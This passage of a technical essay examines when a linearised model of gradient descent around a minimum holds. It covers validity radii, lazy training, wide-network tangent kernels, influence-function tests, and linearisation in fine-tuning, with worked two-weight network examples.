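Meterez and colleagues, and Granziol and Juarev, found negative Hessian eigenvalues in language models, which are harder to reconcile with a minimum. Along a direction with curvature −μ, the linear system multiplies a displacement by 1 + ημ at every step. If μ is a thousandth of the sharpness and η is close to 2/sharpness, the displacement grows by a factor of e in about 500 steps. One could test whether a trained network really leaves along such a direction by continuing to train it and recording the component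 of the weights along that eigenvector.

### What can replace the equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues propose describing the distribution of the weights over time instead of a point that the weights approach. They use an invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over weights that one training step leaves unchanged. In their example, gradient descent on 100 sin(θ₁) sin(θ₂) converges to a point at a learning rate of η = 0.01, but at η = 0.04 it eventually visits a few points in turn. The loss keeps jumping while its average over time becomes constant. They prove that for SGD with weight decay on a broad class of networks, the average change in the loss per step shrinks as 1/√n after n steps, even if the loss has kinks. The theorem explains how a loss curve can flatten without an equilibrium, but it does not predict the level at which the curve flattens.

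*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) studies the function that the network computes. Training may reach different weights from different starting points, but some statistics of the learned function can converge to the same distribution.

For short periods, a linear system around the current weights w₀ is still possible if it keeps the gradient:

δ → (I − ηH)δ − η∇L(w₀)

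Here δ is the displacement from w₀. If H is invertible, the system's equilibrium lies at w₀ − H⁻¹∇L(w₀). Kunin and colleagues used this formula to estimate the centre of their basin, but it can give an estimate even when no minimum exists. For example, L(w) = exp(−w) has no minimum, yet the estimate always lies one unit ahead of the current weight. Recomputing the estimate later in training reveals the error, because the estimate keeps moving and a real minimum would stay in place.

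## How far from the minimum the approximation holds

The linear system becomes exact as the weights approach a minimum. How close they have to be for the approximation to hold depends on how fast the curvature changes with the weights, relative to the curvature itself.

### A validity radius

Suppose the Hessian changes at a rate of at most ρ, so that moving the weights by a distance d changes the curvature in any direction by at most ρd. The true gradient at a displacement δ collects the effect of the Hessian along the straight line from w* to w* + δ:

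∇L(w* + δ) = ∫₀¹ H(w* + sδ) δ ds

The linear system uses H(w*) at every point of this line. At the fraction s of the way, that Hessian is wrong by at most ρs‖δ‖, and integrating over s gives

‖∇L(w* + δ) − Hδ‖ ≤ ½ρ‖δ‖²

Let μ be the smallest curvature among the directions that make up δ, and suppose none of them is flat. The linear gradient Hδ then has length at least μ‖δ‖, so its relative error is at most

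ρ‖δ‖/(2μ)

The error bound reaches 100 percent at a distance of 2μ/ρ from the minimum, which serves as a validity radius. Keeping the bound below 10 percent requires a displacement of less than a tenth of this radius.

In the two-weight network at (1, 1), μ is 2 and ρ is about 4.24, so the radius is 0.94 and the error should reach 10 percent at a distance of 0.094 from the minimum. Along the line a = b, where both weights equal 1 + x, the true derivative is 2x + 3x² + x³ and the linear approximation is 2x. For positive x, the error reaches 10 percent at a distance of 0.092 from the minimum. If the target is a small ε instead of 1, the radius at the balanced minimum shrinks to 0.94√ε.

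No radius larger than 2μ/ρ is safe for every loss. The one-weight loss ½μδ² − ρδ³/6 has gradient μδ − ½ρδ², which is zero again at δ = 2μ/ρ. Training that starts beyond that point moves away from the minimum and never returns, although the linear system predicts that it will.

The bound does not apply to displacements along the valley floor. The linearised gradient is zero for these displacements, so any nonzero true gradient makes the relative error infinite. Measuring displacement from the minimum straight across the valley, rather than from a fixed minimum, removes most of the component along the floor.

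### Why many small curvatures shrink the radius

In a deep network, μ can be tiny. If moving the weights by a distance of 1 can change the Hessian by as much as the sharpness, the radius for a direction a million times flatter than the sharpest one is two millionths.

Directions that barely move during training do not matter, so the length of the run determines which curvatures are relevant. After n steps, a component with curvature below about 1/(ηn) has hardly changed. Setting μ = 1/(ηn) gives a radius of 2/(ρηn), so a run ten times longer has to start ten times closer. With a power-law spectrum, like the one Meterez and colleagues measured, the radius keeps shrinking as the run gets longer, because smaller curvatures keep becoming relevant.

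The bound is often too pessimistic, because it lets the whole displacement act on the flattest direction. Take the loss

L(x,y) = 0.0005x² + 5y² − x²y

with curvature 0.001 along x and 10 along y. Here ρ is 2.3, so the radius is 0.0009. A start at (0.01, 0.05) is almost 60 times further out, and the gradient along x there has the wrong sign and 99 times the predicted size. But y decays at rate 10, so the wrong gradient lasts only a moment and raises x by about 1 percent in total. Afterwards x decays at a rate within 2 percent of the predicted one.

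A start at (0.08, 0) is less than twice as far from the minimum, but gradient flow from there never returns to it. Once y has settled near x²/10, the term x²y makes x grow wherever x exceeds about 0.071. Distance along shallow directions therefore reduces accuracy much more than the same distance along sharp ones, so a single number for the distance to the minimum can be misleading.

### How much the Jacobian changes

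For squared error, the network's Jacobian J gives a more useful condition. Under gradient flow, the vector r of training errors follows

dr/dt = −J(w)J(w)ᵀ r

exactly, at any distance from the minimum. The linear system differs only in freezing J at its value at w*, where H = JᵀJ. The approximation is therefore good for the training errors if J changes little between the start and the minimum.

Let σ = √μ be the smallest singular value of J at w*, and let ‖ΔJ‖ be the size of the change in J. No singular value can change by more than ‖ΔJ‖, so no eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ changes by a larger fraction than about 2‖ΔJ‖/σ. If J changes at a rate of at most β, the condition becomes

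‖δ‖ well below σ/β

This radius shrinks as √μ, whereas the radius from the Hessian shrinks as μ. The guarantee within it is weaker, though, because the eigenvectors can rotate, so the errors in individual directions may mix. The total error still falls at about the predicted slowest rate or faster.

The two-weight network has J = (b, a), so β is 1 and σ at (1, 1) is √2. Moving 0.092 outwards from (1, 1) along a = b increases the kernel a² + b² by 13 percent, from 2 to 2.27.

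One can also estimate the condition from the start, without knowing the minimum. In a linear model, removing an initial error r₀ takes a displacement of at most ‖r₀‖/σ. This is well below σ/β if β‖r₀‖/σ² is well below 1. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use a similar ratio at the initial weights,

β‖r₀‖/‖J‖²

with the largest singular value ‖J‖ in place of the smallest. If the ratio is small, the loss falls considerably before J changes much, and they call such training lazy. For the two-weight network, the ratio is 0.04 at (1.2, 0.9) and about 50 at (0.1, 0.1).

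Whether the largest or the smallest singular value matters again depends on the length of training. Chizat and colleagues prove that after a time equal to K steps of size 1/‖J‖², the outputs of the real and linearised models differ by at most K² times this ratio, relative to the initial error. This bound does not depend on small curvatures. They also prove a bound that holds for all time, provided the initial outputs and the targets, in units set by the scale of the model, are smaller than σ³/(32β‖J‖). The cube makes this condition very strict when some curvatures are small.

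### Why very wide networks stay linear

Chizat and colleagues describe how to make almost any smooth model lazy by multiplying its output by a large factor α, dividing the loss by α², and setting its initial output to zero. The weights then have to move about 1/α as far to fit the data, and over a fixed training time their path differs from the linearised model's by about 1/α².

Width can have a similar effect. Put m copies of the two-weight network side by side and let the output be

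f = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

Start with random weights whose average square is 1, balanced so that the output is zero, and train towards 1. The gradient-flow equations have an exact solution, in which the tangent kernel grows from 2 to

2√(1 + 1/m)

The kernel grows by 41 percent with one copy and by 0.5 percent with 100 copies. With 100 copies, each weight moves by only about 0.05, but the whole weight vector moves by about 0.7, and this distance stays about the same as the number of copies, m, grows.

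Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that wide networks stay linear because their second derivatives shrink as width grows. Small changes in individual weights cannot explain it, because the error of a linear approximation depends on the total distance the weights move. In a network with one hidden layer of width m and a fixed output layer, the second derivatives form a diagonal matrix with entries of order 1/√m. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, so it goes to zero as m grows. The gradient has m entries of the same order, but its length depends on the sum of their squares, so it stays of constant order.

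Liu and colleagues extend this to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with random initial weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the second derivatives are of order 1/√m throughout any ball of fixed radius around the initial weights, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, so a single narrow layer is enough to keep them from being small.

Applying a nonlinear function to a network's output can also break the linear approximation. The tangent kernel of φ(f) is φ′(f)² times that of f. With φ(f) = exp(f), raising exp(f) from 1 to 2 multiplies this factor by four, however wide the network is. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent can still fit the data efficiently in such networks, so fast convergence is not evidence that the linear approximation holds.

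Lee and colleagues prove that, throughout training, the outputs of a fully connected network of width n with squared error stay within a distance of order 1/√n of those of the network linearised at its initial weights. The result requires the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel to be positive, and the step size to be below 2 divided by the sum of the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

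Their experiments suggest that the kernel changes even less than the theorem allows. In networks with three hidden layers of width n, trained on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps, the kernel's relative change fell roughly as 1/n. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained to tell horses from planes on 256 images, closely followed its linearisation in both outputs and individual weights. So did a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with momentum and batches of eight.

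The error grew with the number of training examples, so a larger dataset needs a wider network for the same agreement. These experiments also used small learning rates. With cross-entropy, where the outputs grow forever, any gap that had already opened between the linearised model and the network became much larger late in training.

### Expanding at the start or at the minimum

If a network stays linear from its initial weights to the end of training, J is nearly constant along the path, so the linear system at the minimum is also accurate. The converse is false, because training can change J a lot early on and very little near the end.

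For the two-weight network started at (0.1, 0.1), linearising at the start and linearising at the minimum (1, 1) give very different training times. The true output takes 2.3 time units to reach one half. Linearised at the start, the output takes 34, because the kernel there is only 0.02. Linearised at (1, 1), it takes 0.64, or 0.56 if the output is computed as the product ab of the linear system's weights. The model linearised at the start also ends at weights (5.05, 5.05), where the true output is 25.5 instead of 1.

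The expansion at initialisation needs no training run, but its J contains nothing the network has learned from the data.

Chizat and colleagues measured how much image classifiers lose when J cannot change. They trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with the scale factor α at powers of ten from 1 to 10⁷. Test accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off. They also widened a VGG-11 and a ResNet by factors of eight and seven and compared ordinary training with training at α = 10⁷, where the networks were effectively linear:

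| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised at the start | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised at the start | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Older methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features reached 82 to 84 percent on the same test.

The low training accuracy is surprising because a linear model with this many weights should be able to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to the spread of the curvatures, which makes learning in some directions too slow for a realistic training run. Part of the gap therefore comes from slow training rather than poor features. They accept that sufficiently wide networks become linear, but dispute that networks which perform well are close to that limit.

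### When the kernel settles

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of an ordinary ResNet20 through 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated the kernel as a long vector and measured how much its direction changed over every 0.4 epochs. The direction changed quickly for two or three epochs, then much more slowly, at a constant, nonzero speed. The same pattern appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, so reductions in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown. But this measure ignores the kernel's overall size, so it would show no change if every entry in the kernel doubled, even though every curvature would double too.

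One experiment tested the linear approximation by training the network normally up to some epoch, replacing it with its first-order expansion at that point, and continuing to train the expansion. An expansion made after three or four epochs reached at most a third of the error of one made at the initial weights. An expansion made somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 did about as well as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

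This is good evidence that a model linear in the weights can replace the network for the last half of training, and perhaps more, without loss of accuracy. However, Fort and colleagues compared error rates, and two networks can have equal error rates with quite different weights. They also stopped each linear run where its test error was lowest, which favours the linear model.

To separate the effect of distance from that of step size, they also continued training the real network from the chosen epoch with a very small learning rate, instead of linearising it. After the first few epochs, this did no better than the linear expansion. The remaining gap to ordinary training, which lasted until epoch 30 to 90, therefore comes from large steps. Cohen and colleagues also found that training on the quadratic approximation diverged with large steps.

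Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on differently ordered batches. When they made the copies within the first two or three epochs, the copies ended in separate regions of low loss, and an expansion around one poorly predicted the test error at the other. When they made the copies later, both ended in the same region, and the expansion approximately predicted the test error there. So after the first few epochs, a linear expansion can be useful over a region large enough to contain the end points of several runs.

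### Influence functions as a test

The influence functions described earlier use the linear system at the minimum to predict how the minimum shifts when a training example is removed. Retraining without that example tests the prediction directly.

The validity radius suggests when the prediction should fail. Along a direction with curvature μ, removing an example whose gradient has size g shifts the minimum by g/(Nμ). This shift must be small compared with 2μ/ρ, so g/N must be small compared with 2μ²/ρ. Because this limit scales with μ², halving the curvature reduces it by a factor of four. For the one-weight loss ½μδ² − ρδ³/6, removing an example that pushes δ towards positive values eliminates the minimum once g/N exceeds μ²/(2ρ).

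Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence-function predictions of the effect of removing a training example. They used a network small enough for an exact Hessian and trained it for 60,000 steps on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. They then removed one example at a time and continued training for 7,500 steps. With weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97, where 1 means that both rank the examples identically. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they added 0.001 to its eigenvalues to invert it, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56, as did adding layers.

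Weight decay also helped in image classifiers trained on MNIST. The Pearson correlation for a small convolutional network with 2,600 weights was 0.95 with weight decay and 0.41 without it, and for a ResNet-50 it was 0.24 and 0.08. These results fit the idea that small curvatures cause the errors. The CIFAR-10 result fits less well, because the correlation for a VGG13 network was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

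For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15. But training for two more epochs on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, so further training could easily mask the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the linear approximation holds.

### Separating the linearisation error

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

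- The warm-start gap is the difference between training again from the original initial weights and continuing from the trained ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, a penalty ½τ‖w − w*‖² that makes the Hessian invertible.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped before reaching a minimum, so further training moves the weights even if no example is missing.
- The linearisation error is the effect of replacing the network with its first-order expansion and the loss with a quadratic.
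- The solver error comes from inverting the Hessian approximately.

The warm-start gap can be large at an interpolating minimum. Every example's loss gradient is zero there, so the damped formula predicts that removing one example has no effect. This is correct for training that continues from w*. Retraining from the original initialisation will usually end at a different minimum, since the remaining examples allow more minima.

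To isolate the linearisation error, Bae and colleagues defined a new training objective, whose solution they call the proximal Bregman response function. The objective keeps the network's predictions on the training set close to their current values, raises the loss on the removed example and penalises distance from the current weights. For squared error, the prediction term is the training loss with the targets replaced by the network's current outputs. The current weights w_s are therefore an interpolating minimum of this term, even if training never converged, and its Hessian at w_s is exactly JᵀJ.

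They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from each of several networks and measured how far the outputs on the training set moved at each stage. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every network. For most of them, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. For networks trained on MNIST, the correlations between the influence estimates and three kinds of actual change in the test loss were:

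| Network | Training again from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Solving the new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that the linear system predicts small displacements well, because the new problem uses the real, nonlinear network. But the new problem is also easier, because its damping (τ = 0.001) raises every curvature by 0.001. This limits how far the weights can move along shallow directions, where the linear system is least reliable. The experiment does not show how well the linear system would do without damping.

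As the theory suggests, the linearisation error fell as the network got wider and as the damping increased, and it rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once. The width result seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, who found worse correlations in wider networks. One explanation is that Basu's group measured the total mismatch, and a wider network has more flat directions and so more minima where retraining can end.

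### Influence functions in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated the proximal Bregman response function for models with up to 52 billion weights. Direct tests at that scale require a great deal of compute, and smaller tests have given mixed results.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence-function estimates performed poorly in most of their settings. They give three reasons: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and a weak connection between changes in a model's weights and changes in its behaviour. None of these is a failure of the linear system at a true minimum, but without convergence there may be no such minimum.

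Random variation between training runs can also hide a correct prediction. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete. The order of the data and the initial weights changed the output much more than removing one example did, so the predicted effects of removal had a correlation close to zero with those measured in single retrained networks. A clear correlation appeared only after averaging over many runs. The predicted effects came from differentiating through the training process step by step, so this result does not confirm the Hessian formula, but it shows that noise in the reference measurements can produce a correlation near zero.

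The averaging requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT2-small, a language model, fine-tuned on 1,024 text sequences. Measuring the effect of removing each of 50 sequences, with 50 random seeds, takes 2,550 runs.

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the problem of small effects by removing a whole group of sentences at once in their retraining test. They trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three substitutes for the Hessian: the identity matrix, which ignores curvature; correlations between gradients; and K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with a Kronecker product. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve the scores.

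This is a weak test of the linear system because removing so many sentences changes the loss a lot, and because Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to unit length, which discards the predicted size of the shift.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a model on a new task, often with few examples and small steps. The weights may not move far, so an expansion around the pretrained weights w₀ could describe the whole process. This expansion lies between the two discussed above, because w₀ is neither random nor a minimum of the new loss.

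How far the weights have to move depends on the task. Suppose the two-weight network has reached (1, 1), and its target changes from 1 to 1.1. The model linearised at (1, 1) ends at (1.05, 1.05), where the network's actual output is 1.1025. If the target changes to 4 instead, the linearised model ends at (2.5, 2.5), where the actual output is 6.25. The error is larger because the linearised model keeps the kernel fixed at 2, while the network's kernel would have to grow to 8 to fit the new target.

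Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on 14 language tasks. They adapted tangent kernel theory to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Fine-tuning often followed the fixed-kernel dynamics when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model learned in pretraining. This fits the two-weight example, where a small change of target keeps the weights in the linear region.

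*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) linearises the network in the weight matrix of a chosen layer to make a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning match the results of changing all the weights. It cites earlier experiments as support for the approximation in pretrained language models.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning did not follow the linear model in some earlier results, and that previous studies did not measure how close the two are. It adds the penalty (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights back towards the pretrained ones, and gives a proof and experiments to show that this keeps fine-tuning in the linear regime.

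A short calculation shows why the penalty works. Gradient flow never raises the penalised loss, which starts at L(w₀), so

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ √(2L(w₀)/γ)

at all times. A large enough γ therefore keeps the weights within any chosen distance of the start. It also adds γ to every curvature, which enlarges the validity radius.

Penalising movement away from the starting weights also worsens the fit to the new task. When the target of the two-weight network changes from 1 to 4, keeping each weight within 0.1 of its start requires a penalty strength γ of about 31, and the output then rises only to 1.21. When fine-tuning has to change the model that much, a penalty can make the linear system accurate only by preventing most of the learning.
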